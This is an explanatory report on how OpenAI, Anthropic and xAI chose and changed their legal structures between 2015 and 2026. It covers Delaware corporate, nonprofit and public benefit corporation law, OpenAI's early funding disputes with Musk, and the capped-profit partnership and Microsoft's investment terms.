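# How frontier AI developers changed their legal forms, 2015 to 2026

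## What a company's legal form decides

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Between 2015 and 2026 they tried an unusual range of legal forms, or types of legal entity, including a charity, a partnership with capped returns, and a corporation with a stated public purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic each adopted a mission to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. How much that mission counts when it conflicts with making money depends largely on the company's legal form.

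Most large American companies incorporate in the state of Delaware. OpenAI and Anthropic did too, so Delaware law governs most of this history. Five questions bring out what a form does:

1. Whose interests must the directors serve?
2. Who elects and removes the directors?
3. Who receives the profits?
4. Who can go to court over the mission?
5. What vote ends the arrangement?

Control rights are the power to elect and remove directors or to approve major decisions. Economic rights are claims on a company's profits and on its value when sold. The name of a company's legal form is a poor guide to who holds these rights, because quite different people may choose the board in two companies with the same form.

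### The ordinary stock corporation

The other legal forms depart from the ordinary for-profit corporation, whose directors owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its stockholders. These are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit. The duty of care requires directors, roughly, to inform themselves before deciding, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. *2020 Proposed Amendments to the General Corporation Law* (2020), by the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, described the directors' task as maximizing value for stockholders. Lawyers have long argued over how far directors may favor customers or the public over stockholders. Anthropic acknowledged this debate when it explained its own structure, but left it open.

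Under Delaware law, directors' duties are specific to the firm they run. The Delaware courts relied on this rule to dismiss a complaint about Meta, the owner of Facebook, in which a stockholder argued that directors should protect investors who own shares in many companies and lose when one company profits at the others' expense.

Stockholders elect the directors. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can also remove any director, with or without cause, though they normally need cause if the directors serve staggered terms. A corporation's charter, or certificate of incorporation, states its purpose and the rights of its shares. Under the Delaware Code, each share carries one vote unless the charter sets another number. The charter can also give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, and then only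 that class can remove those directors without cause.

That last rule lets a company separate control from financial ownership. Suppose investors pay $10 billion for shares that elect two of five directors, while a separate class of a few shares, with almost no claim on profits, elects the other three. The investors own nearly all of the company's value but cannot elect a majority of its board. Anthropic created a similar share class for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the financial claim of the trust's shares as "very small". Founders can also use a separate share class to keep control after they have sold most of the stock.

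In a conventional Delaware corporation, profits go to the stockholders, as dividends or as a higher price when they sell their shares. The charter doesn't have to state a mission. Under the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, it can give the purpose as any lawful activity. Stockholders can sue directors for breach of duty, often on the corporation's behalf in what is called a derivative suit. An ordinary business decision is hard to challenge this way because, under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess directors who informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal interest in the outcome. The charter may also free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

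Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the board must first adopt a resolution to change the charter, and the holders of a majority of the outstanding stock must then approve the change. Because the majority is counted from all outstanding stock, not voting has the same effect as voting no. A class of stock votes separately, and can block the amendment, if the amendment would harm the class's special rights. If the charter requires a larger vote for some action, removing that requirement takes the same larger vote. Delaware revised these rules with effect from August 1, 2026. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) describes the revision, which clarifies a narrower voting standard for matters such as the number of authorized shares and keeps the majority rule for other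 amendments.

Stockholders cannot amend the charter without the board, however many of them want to, so whoever elects the board also controls the first step in changing the company's legal form.

### The nonprofit corporation

A nonprofit corporation has no owners and issues no stock. Its assets must serve the charitable purpose in its charter. It can pay salaries, hold investments and own shares in a business, but nobody may take the surplus as profit.

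Some nonprofits have members, who elect the board much as stockholders would. Others have none, and the sitting directors choose their successors. The people who supply the money have little control, as *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc* (Wright, 2026) shows. The charity had no members, and its founder was the only director. When he died in 2022, nobody had authority to act, yet about $80,000 still went to good causes in the foundation's name. His widow later asked Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, to confirm her as director and backdate her election to the day of those gifts. Wright, a magistrate of the court, recommended refusal because the widow was not among the people the statute allows to apply, and the court could not backdate an election in any case. Wright also cited an older Delaware decision that neither donors nor their heirs have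 standing (the right to bring a case) over how a charity uses the donors' gifts.

The state attorney general is responsible for holding the directors to the purpose. In the leading Delaware case, *Oberly v. Kirby* (Walsh, 1991), a foundation had swapped its large stake in a company called Alleghany for American Express shares. All four of the foundation's directors owned Alleghany stock, so they had a motive to favor the other side of the deal. The attorney general asked the court to apply trust law, which almost never allows trustees to deal with themselves. The state's Supreme Court instead applied the looser standards of corporate law and upheld the swap. Under those standards, such a deal can stand if independent directors approve it, or if the interested directors prove to a court that it was entirely fair.

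The attorney general had objected that the beneficiaries would then depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". Walsh did not dispute this. Delaware law makes that official responsible for representing the beneficiaries, and an attorney general who lets a deal pass has in effect ratified it on their behalf. The weakness of the nonprofit form in protecting a mission is that only one office can enforce the purpose, and that office can decline to act, settle or run short of staff.

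A state attorney general's oversight of a nonprofit can be formidable. When OpenAI, a Delaware nonprofit since 2015, planned to restructure, Attorney General Kathy Jennings spent a year reviewing the plan and hired a financial adviser. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the beneficiaries she represented were "all of humanity". More than one state may review such a plan, because essentially every state attorney general can oversee charitable trusts and the people who run them, as the legal scholar Brody explains. California's attorney general reviewed OpenAI's plan alongside Jennings.

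On paper, a nonprofit needs an easier vote to change its legal form than any other corporation does. A majority of the whole board can amend its charter unless the charter gives members a vote. But the assets remain subject to the charitable purpose, and the attorney general can contest a transfer that shortchanges that purpose. A nonprofit corporation without stock also may not merge with a public benefit corporation.

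### Partnerships and limited liability companies

A limited partnership has a general partner, who manages it, and limited partners, who invest. A limited liability company, or LLC, has members, who may run it themselves or leave that to managers. In both, a private agreement sets most of the rules that statute and charter set for a corporation.

The Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* allows an LLC's agreement to expand, restrict or eliminate fiduciary duties, so an investor can sign away the right to have the managers look after the investor's money. The agreement cannot eliminate the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, an unwritten promise not to defeat the parties' bargain. If the agreement does not address fiduciary duties, the ordinary ones apply. Morris James' *Chancery Addresses Whether LLC Agreement Modified or Eliminated Fiduciary Duties* reports that the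 intent to eliminate them must be "plain and unambiguous". The Delaware Code gives limited partnerships the same freedom of contract.

A limited partnership agreement can set payouts and control flexibly. In OpenAI's capped-profit partnership, which lasted from 2019 to 2025, investors' returns stopped at a fixed multiple and the rest belonged to the nonprofit. An agreement can also give one party every important decision. The Delaware Code even allows it to permit amendments without the vote of any limited partner, so there is no general rule for what vote ends the arrangement.

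Such an agreement can include a mission clause that takes priority over profit. But a contract ordinarily gives rights only to its parties, and the public is not one of them. If a charity is a party, its directors must use its contractual rights for the charitable purpose, and the attorney general can press them to do so.

### The Delaware public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit corporation with stockholders, dividends and an elected board. Delaware's version dates from August 1, 2013, according to H2O's *Public Benefit Corporations*, an online casebook. Nevada has a separate benefit statute, which xAI used in 2023. The rules above on stockholders' votes and share classes also apply to PBCs. All the differences between a Delaware PBC and an ordinary Delaware corporation come from a few sections in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*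 subchapter.

The charter must name at least one specific public benefit. This can be any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on a group of people, entities, communities or interests other than the stockholders in their role as stockholders. The company writes this clause itself, and the statute doesn't specify how ambitious the benefit must be.

Section 365 then requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named public benefit. It doesn't specify how much weight each should get, so a board could give 90% of the weight to either profit or the public benefit and still say it had balanced them.

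The same section makes that balance very hard to challenge. Directors meet their duties if they inform themselves, have no personal stake in the outcome, and reach a decision that at least some sensible person could endorse. Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict of interest, although it gives directors a reason to favor profit. Unless the charter provides otherwise, if directors without a conflict fail to balance, that failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules on directors' liability. A charter clause that protects directors from damages for carelessness will therefore usually cover this failure too.

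Section 367 limits who may sue over the balance. The plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they file. For a company on a national stock exchange, the threshold is the lesser of 2% and shares worth $2 million. If a private PBC is worth $100 billion and has one class of stock, plaintiffs need about $2 billion of it. If the company lists, they need only $2 million, as they would at any listed company worth more than $100 million. A listing therefore allows far more shareholders to sue, though it doesn't make the case easier to win.

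Under section 365, directors owe no duty to people merely for having an interest in the public benefit or being affected by the company's conduct. A town, a user or a safety charity cannot sue to enforce the balancing requirement unless it buys enough stock. The company must report on its progress to stockholders at least once every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. Outside evaluation is also optional, according to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020).

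The balancing duty is worded as a command but works mostly as a permission. A board that wants to put its mission ahead of some profit has strong legal protection, stronger than in an ordinary corporation. An unwilling board can seldom be forced to do so, and only investors, whom the mission may cost money, have the right to try. Anthropic said it went further than the PBC form because the form makes it lawful for directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to anyone other than stockholders.

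The 2019 version of the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* required approval from two-thirds of the outstanding stock for an ordinary corporation to become a public benefit corporation (PBC), or for a PBC to stop being one. House Bill 341, which became law on July 16, 2020, repealed both requirements. Either change now requires a board resolution and approval from a majority of the outstanding stock, unless the charter sets a higher threshold.

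The bill also removed a special right of appraisal, which had let stockholders who did not vote for a conversion into a PBC demand cash for their shares. Richards, Layton & Finger explained that this right had kept many private companies from converting, because few would risk having to find the cash. The bill also made the protection for directors' balancing decisions automatic, where a company had previously needed to write it into its charter. These changes made becoming a PBC more attractive, but the bill also made PBC status easier to give up. A company that wants its mission to survive even if its stockholders change their minds therefore has to put stronger protection in its charter.

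### One decision under four forms

Suppose testers find that a finished AI model could help people build weapons. The board could delay its release for six months, which would cost the company $1 billion in expected revenue, or release it despite the warning. The company's legal form affects who could challenge either decision. People injured by a released model might sue under ordinary injury law whatever the company's form.

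In an ordinary corporation, a stockholder could sue over the delay but would probably lose if the directors had studied the evidence and could connect caution to the company's own interests, such as avoiding lawsuits or keeping customers. Directors who announced that they were sacrificing stockholders' money purely for the public would have a weaker defense. If the board released the model, stockholders could sue only over harm to the company, and the Meta decision would work against an investor whose other holdings suffered. In either case, the more realistic threat to the directors is an election, because stockholders who dislike their choice can replace them.

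A PBC's board could openly defend the delay as a benefit to the public. Stockholders with enough stock could still bring a claim that the board had neglected their financial interests, but they would have to show that the directors had a conflict of interest, failed to inform themselves, or made a decision that no sensible person would approve. Stockholders who thought a release was reckless would need the same stake and face the same test, and a person of sound judgment might accept a $1 billion opportunity as a reason to release. Stockholders would also still elect the board, unless the charter gave that power to someone else.

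Nobody in a nonprofit has a claim to the lost $1 billion. The attorney general could challenge the delay only by arguing that it betrayed the charitable purpose, and that argument is hard to imagine if the purpose is safe AI. A release would be easier to challenge, especially if directors stood to gain from it personally. Even so, corporate standards would probably apply under *Oberly*, and directors who honestly concluded that release served the mission would have a good defense. Donors, users and worried employees could write to the attorney general but could not sue in the attorney general's place.

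For a partnership or LLC, the answer depends on the agreement. If it plainly waives fiduciary duties and puts the mission first, investors could challenge the delay only as a breach of the contract or of the covenant of good faith. If the agreement doesn't address these points, they could argue that the managers had breached their ordinary fiduciary duties. Any party with a contractual right to insist on safety, such as a nonprofit that controlled the general partner, could challenge a release. If that nonprofit did nothing, the attorney general could ask its directors to explain why.

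### Main changes, 2015 to 2026

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | OpenAI | Incorporates as a Delaware nonprofit corporation |
| 2019 | OpenAI | Adopts the capped-profit partnership |
| 2021 | Anthropic | Begins as a Delaware PBC |
| 2023 | Anthropic | Creates Class T stock for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| 2023 | xAI | Becomes a Nevada benefit corporation, a status it later loses |
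| October 9, 2024 | OpenAI | Delaware's attorney general opens a review of its planned conversion |
| October 28, 2025 | OpenAI | Recapitalizes as OpenAI Group PBC, under the control of the OpenAI Foundation |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Seeks a stock market listing, with Class F stock that gives the co-founders 50.1% of the general vote |

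## OpenAI as a nonprofit corporation, 2015 to 2019

OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its founders included Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator; Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX; Greg Brockman, a software engineer; and Ilya Sutskever, an AI researcher from Google. Jonathan Levy, later OpenAI's secretary and treasurer, signed the certificate of incorporation on December 8, 2015, and the founders announced the organization three days later.

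### The founding documents

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's registry of charities, includes the certificate and bylaws. The corporation's specific purpose was to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The technology would benefit the public, and the corporation would seek to open-source it (publish it for anyone to use) "when applicable", a phrase that left the directors free to withhold work.

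The purpose clause mentions neither safety nor artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match or exceed people across a very broad range of tasks. OpenAI rewrote the clause around AGI in April 2020, according to a court motion by OpenAI (2025), and replaced the aim of open-sourcing the technology with the aim of distributing it.

The certificate irrevocably dedicated the corporation's property to its purpose. If OpenAI dissolved, any assets left after paying its debts would go to another charity or to a government.

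The bylaws gave sitting directors the power to elect and remove directors. In the 2017 filing, OpenAI listed only Musk, Altman and Christopher Clark as directors, not Brockman or Sutskever. Altman had told Musk in November 2015 that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release technology that could endanger humanity, but no heading in the filed bylaws concerns such releases.

OpenAI applied for federal tax exemption in September 2016 and received it that November. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI told the tax authorities in its application that it planned no joint ventures with for-profit organizations and no role in developing commercial products. A nonprofit lawyer quoted in the article considered it acceptable for such plans to change later, as long as the charity reported the change on its annual returns.

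### Why the founders chose a charity

OpenAI's public reason for forming as a nonprofit was independence from investors. Brockman and Sutskever wrote in the founding announcement that freedom from financial obligations would let the researchers focus on a positive human impact (reproduced in Conn, 2015, *OpenAI Announced*).

The founders' private emails, many of which became public through Musk's later lawsuit, reveal other motives, including competition with Google, which owned the leading AI lab, DeepMind. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a nonprofit so that the technology would belong to the world, with startup-like pay for the people who built it.

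The other motive was recruiting. Brockman wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group because he thought this would appeal to researchers. Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. Openness was also partly a hiring tool. Musk agreed when Sutskever told the others in January 2016 that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the short term, but that OpenAI could stop sharing its science as it got closer to building AI.

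Three weeks before OpenAI's launch, Musk called the planned nonprofit structure less than optimal and suggested an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit beside it. He objected in particular to paying researchers a salary from the nonprofit plus Y Combinator stock, which he thought would muddy their incentives.

That plan got around the first practical limit of the nonprofit form, which was that a charity has no shares to offer its staff. Founding employees got $275,000 a year and a small amount of YC stock, and later recruits could take their bonuses in YC or SpaceX stock. The salaries included a $100,000 raise that OpenAI gave the day after its launch because Altman had heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers. Facebook had verbally offered one of the founding researchers about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI still hired well, but it relied on stock in other companies to do so.

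### The $1 billion pledge and the money received

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion because a smaller figure would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. The World Economic Forum's *How can we ensure AI benefits humanity?* (2015) names the investors Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel among the backers, along with Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) reported that the founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the money in the next few years.

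OpenAI's tax filings record about $133.2 million in contributions from 2016 to 2020, or 13% of the announced sum. Musk gave roughly $38 million of it. According to the court's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* in his lawsuit (available on FindLaw), Musk gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent until September 2020. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) put his total at less than $45 million and other donors' at more than $90 million, which is consistent with the court's figures. Altman had asked Musk in February 2016 for $20 million a year for three years, according to The Tech Emails, an online index of the trial emails. Musk paid at that rate but stopped after about $25 million.

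In November 2017 Musk complained that he had supplied 70% of the cash, according to Brockman's notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). If he was right, the other donors together had given only about $12 million by then, and most of their money arrived later. The pledge therefore poorly predicted donations in the first two years, but donations continued after Musk's quarterly gifts ended.

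OpenAI also received in-kind support. Under draft terms from September 2016, Microsoft would have supplied computing worth $60 million over three years for $10 million. Musk said the offer's marketing requirements made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped them.

### The 2017 talks about a for-profit arm

In June 2017 Sutskever reported that researchers could now link hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI systems, and run one experiment 100 times larger than a single machine could. An academic-sized lab could no longer keep up with Google by being clever. In July he asked to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million for equipment and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. He estimated that Google Brain, another Google lab, had about 100,000 GPUs. Hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially each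 year, though he thought people could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware.

OpenAI later said that in 2017 it had expected to need billions of dollars per year, much more than Sutskever's total of under $10 billion. Both amounts were far more than the charity was raising.

Brockman, Sutskever and Musk discussed OpenAI's structure on July 13. According to Brockman's messages that night, Musk said that a nonprofit had definitely been right early on but might not be right now, and the other two agreed. They also considered merging with Cerebras, a chip startup. A week later Brockman proposed to Musk that OpenAI be a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, and then a government project at some unknown date. On August 11 OpenAI's software beat a top professional at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2,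 and Musk called this the triggering event for the next step.

The founders then bargained for six weeks over the new company. OpenAI published many of the messages in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise between $200 million and $1 billion at the outset. They would accept near-total control by Musk for two or three years if he put in 5 to 10 hours a week, but wanted a firm guarantee that he would then give it up. When Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, passed this on, Musk called it very annoying and told her to encourage them to start their own company, but the talks continued.

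Altman testified at the trial that Musk early on wanted 90% of the equity, DW reported. By September 4, Brockman and Zilis understood him to be fairly firm on 50% to 60%. According to Local News Matters, Brockman was at first inclined toward an equal split, but he and Sutskever proposed a bare majority for Musk and 11% each for themselves.

Musk set out his terms for the board on September 13. He would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats filled by a vote of the common shareholders. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". As new investors and independent directors joined, his four seats would go from a majority of 7 to a third of 12, and then to a quarter of 16. He also wanted to be chief executive. On September 15 his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called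 Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. for the venture.

Musk told jurors at the trial that he had meant his majority to dilute quickly, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. OpenAI answered that nothing guaranteed this, according to Ortutay's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*. Musk's own email supports OpenAI's answer. Each new director would have needed the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so his four appointees could have blocked every addition and kept their majority for as long as he liked.

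Sutskever and Brockman pulled back on September 20, writing to Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" and that they doubted he would give it up once the company was close to success. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive, and admitted that the prospect of a financial return had kept them from raising control earlier. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was "a fool who is essentially providing free funding" for their startup. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

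Musk later said he had insisted that OpenAI remain philanthropic while his co-founders secretly planned to profit. OpenAI says he agreed to a for-profit and left when he couldn't control it. The fuller call notes that OpenAI published in 2026 support its claim that he agreed to a for-profit. Musk's lawyers quoted the phrase "philanthropic endeavor" from a sentence in which he asked how to move from a nonprofit to a benefit corporation or an ordinary corporation. But he also said that the nonprofit should continue in some form.

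Musk has the better case on candor. After the talks collapsed, Altman and Brockman told him through Zilis that they wanted to continue as a nonprofit. On November 6 Brockman wrote in his private notes that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a benefit corporation, and that it would be a lie to say they were committed to the nonprofit and then convert three months later. He predicted that if they converted without Musk, Musk could correctly say they hadn't been honest with him. OpenAI replies that Musk had demanded a specific commitment, including two more board seats for him and promises not to quit, and that Brockman and Sutskever never gave it.

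### The Tesla proposal and Musk's departure

Musk next proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla. By OpenAI's account, the move would have given it an immediate budget of $1 billion, with more each year. Sutskever and Brockman had objected in September that Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not match OpenAI's mission, and OpenAI's staff did not want to work there. In January 2018, the founders considered selling a digital currency to raise $10 billion through a for-profit subsidiary. Members of the safety team raised concerns, and Musk withdrew his support within weeks.

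On January 31 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He saw two ways to avoid this: a major expansion of OpenAI, paid for by far larger donations, or a major expansion of AI work at Tesla. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, emailed him that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing costs. Karpathy suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use it as a "cash cow", with self-driving cars paying for the research. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever with his endorsement.

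Musk resigned from the board on February 20, 2018. OpenAI says he left to build AGI at Tesla and thought OpenAI had no chance of success, but wished it well in raising money. Musk testified that he had been losing confidence in Altman and Brockman since the 2017 talks, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Both explanations could be true. He agreed to keep advising and donating, and paid just under $10 million more in rent. That December he told the founders that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He sued OpenAI in 2024. A jury found that he had sued too late and did not decide who was right, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

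### Could the nonprofit have raised enough?

A charity can earn revenue and borrow, but it cannot sell equity. The lack of shares for employees had affected OpenAI since its first job offers. Its dependence on one large donor became a problem in 2017, when Musk withheld money during that year's talks and Hoffman had to cover salaries and operations. The inability to sell shares to investors was still mostly a problem expected later. In November 2017, Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money wouldn't make it move faster.

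Donations might have covered $150 million a year. Altman saw a definite path to raising tens of millions of dollars, while Brockman and Sutskever believed they could raise hundreds of millions. Altman also mentioned a donor who disliked the for-profit plan and might give $100 million, but who had not firmly committed. The full $1 billion pledge would have paid for more than six years at that rate, but actual donations over five years totaled less than $150 million. Donations in 2019 and 2020 may understate what a pure charity could have raised, since by then backers could invest for a return instead.

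Ten billion dollars was ten times the pledge and about 75 times what donors gave. Brockman reported that the people he approached in early 2018 had a "very large appetite for investments" but only an "appetite" for donations. Microsoft and other backers were unwilling to donate billions, according to Fortune (2025).

Loans could not have filled the funding gap. Altman lent OpenAI $10 million early on, but a commercial lender wants repayment on a schedule whether or not the research works, and earns nothing extra if it succeeds. At 8%, interest on a $1 billion loan would have been $80 million a year, and OpenAI had no product revenue to pay it. The law lets charities sell things, so OpenAI could have built a product, but Karpathy warned that this would take a long time and draw effort away from research.

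A government could have afforded the project. Sutskever compared AI hardware to particle accelerators, and European governments had paid billions for the largest of those. But Brockman had written question marks instead of a date for his government phase, and state funding would probably have brought state control.

The nonprofit was workable as a research lab if its donors paid what they had announced. It was poorly suited to matching Google's spending, a strategy the founders had chosen themselves. They could still raise money from investors without abolishing the charity, because a charity can control a company that takes investment. By March 2018, Altman was working on an investment for large companies that would cap their returns, an idea that led to the 2019 partnership.

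## OpenAI's capped-profit partnership, 2019 to 2025

On March 11, 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership controlled by the existing nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a negotiated limit, and any profit above the limit would belong to the nonprofit. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff and knew of no existing legal structure that balanced raising this money with serving its mission.

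OpenAI's computing costs were rising fast. GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier, according to OpenAI (2025) in its court answer to Musk. In October 2019 Altman, by then chief executive, told a conference that OpenAI would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised" (Vanian, 2019).

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, saw early on that donors might object. When he heard about the plans in March 2018, he asked colleagues whether the big donors knew, according to emails that GeekWire found among documents from Musk's lawsuit. At least one donor, Musk, knew before the announcement. OpenAI offered him a stake, which he declined, and on the day of the announcement he asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit company.

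### The entities and who controlled them

OpenAI formed the partnership and its general partner on September 19, 2018, six months before the announcement. The nonprofit wholly owned the general partner, OpenAI GP, L.L.C. The partnership, originally named SummerSafe, L.P., did the research and employed around 100 people, most of OpenAI's staff. Investors and employees were the limited partners. The nonprofit's board therefore governed OpenAI through the general partner, regardless of how much of the profit belonged to others.

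In January 2023, around the time Microsoft invested $10 billion, OpenAI converted the partnership into a limited liability company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, which became a subsidiary of a new capped-profit company, OpenAI Global, LLC. The profit caps remained, and OpenAI GP still managed the business for the nonprofit.

| Entity | Formed | Role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc. | December 8, 2015 | The nonprofit, whose board had final control |
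| OpenAI GP, L.L.C. | September 19, 2018 | General partner and later manager, wholly owned by the nonprofit |
| OpenAI, L.P. | September 19, 2018 | Operating business; became OpenAI OpCo, LLC on January 23, 2023 |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | December 28, 2022 | Capped-profit company in which Microsoft held its interest |
| OpenAI Holdings, LLC | March 17, 2023 | Holding company for the nonprofit, employees and other investors |

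By September 2025 the holding company was the majority owner of OpenAI Global and Microsoft had a minority economic interest, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. *OpenAI corporate structure*, a chart Domdomegg compiled from court filings and company emails, shows that employees held their equity through Aestas Management Company, LLC, whose subsidiary owned part of OpenAI Holdings. The nonprofit's manager, OpenAI GP, was also the director and executive officer of Aestas Management.

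### What investors agreed to

Every investor and employee signed an agreement that put the mission ahead of their returns, and the paperwork opened with this priority set out in a large purple box. OpenAI LP's first duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the certificate of incorporation, even if its partners lost some or all of their stake. In the later operating agreement for OpenAI Global, OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

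OpenAI allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the mission and the limited partners' interests might conflict, including decisions about payouts. In March 2019, three of the eight directors (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) worked for OpenAI. The charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, one of the other five, was among the first investors.

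These terms were stricter than the balancing duty of a PBC's directors. Under OpenAI's operating agreement, the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter to the attorneys general from critics of OpenAI's later restructuring, explained that the attorneys general could enforce this priority through the nonprofit, because its board had full management control over the business. But OpenAI never had to publish its full operating agreement.

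Fortune reported that investors had no voting rights over management decisions, but a June 2019 OpenAI memo listed "Major Decisions" that needed the limited partners' approval, including changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. The partners' votes depended on how much they had contributed. Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85% of the total, which implies that the others had contributed about $176 million. Microsoft could therefore block any of these decisions, although it could not appoint any directors.

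Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial that Microsoft also gained the right to place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI. The nonprofit's board could decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft had no rights to technology from that point on.

### How the cap worked

An investor who puts in I under a cap of m times receives at most m × I. The nonprofit receives whatever the investor's stake would have earned beyond that amount. In the first round, m was 100, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to:

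100 × $10 million = $1 billion

If a $10 million stake's share of profits came to $600 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it came to $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion, the cap, and the nonprofit would receive the other $4 billion. Until a stake reaches its cap, its owner benefits from higher profits just as an ordinary stockholder does. TechCrunch used the same $10 million example in 2019 when it reported worries that the new OpenAI might be no different from other AI startups.

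The 100-fold cap covered only the first round, whose investors included Hoffman's foundation and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. Microsoft was not part of that round, according to Fortune (2019). OpenAI negotiated each later investor's cap separately and expected the multiples to fall as the risk fell. They apparently did, since *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online forum post that gathered the public evidence, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". At a ninefold cap, a $10 million investment could return at most $90 million.

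The post also cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the caps would grow by 20% a year starting in 2025. OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged such a change. Evidence of a similar term for Microsoft emerged at the 2026 trial.

### Microsoft's investments and profit share

Microsoft invested in three stages:

- In July 2019 it agreed to put in $1 billion, with an option for another $1 billion, and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider with a license to sell its technology.
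- In March 2021 it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, which neither company disclosed until 2023.
- In January 2023 it committed $10 billion, at a valuation of about $29 billion.

It was unclear how much of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI was cash. Kahn (2023), in *Who's getting the better deal in Microsoft's $10 billion tie-up*, thought that much of it might be computing power.

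Kahn also reported the profit split, citing documents and people familiar with the deal. Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its $13 billion, then 49% until it had made a further $92 billion, after which its stake would pass to the nonprofit. OpenAI would need to earn about $205 billion in profits before Microsoft's claim ended, with about $17 billion in the first stage and $188 billion in the second. It had projected a loss of $544 million for 2022. Kahn calculated that paying Microsoft off would take about a decade even if OpenAI made $350 million in 2024 and doubled its profits every year.

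The $92 billion figure, previously known only from press reports, also appears as the target return in Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported this after lawyers disclosed the documents in court. The target is about seven times the $13 billion invested, or eight times if Microsoft also got its investment back. Both multiples fit Altman's "single digits". The 75% and 49% shares still depend on Kahn's reporting.

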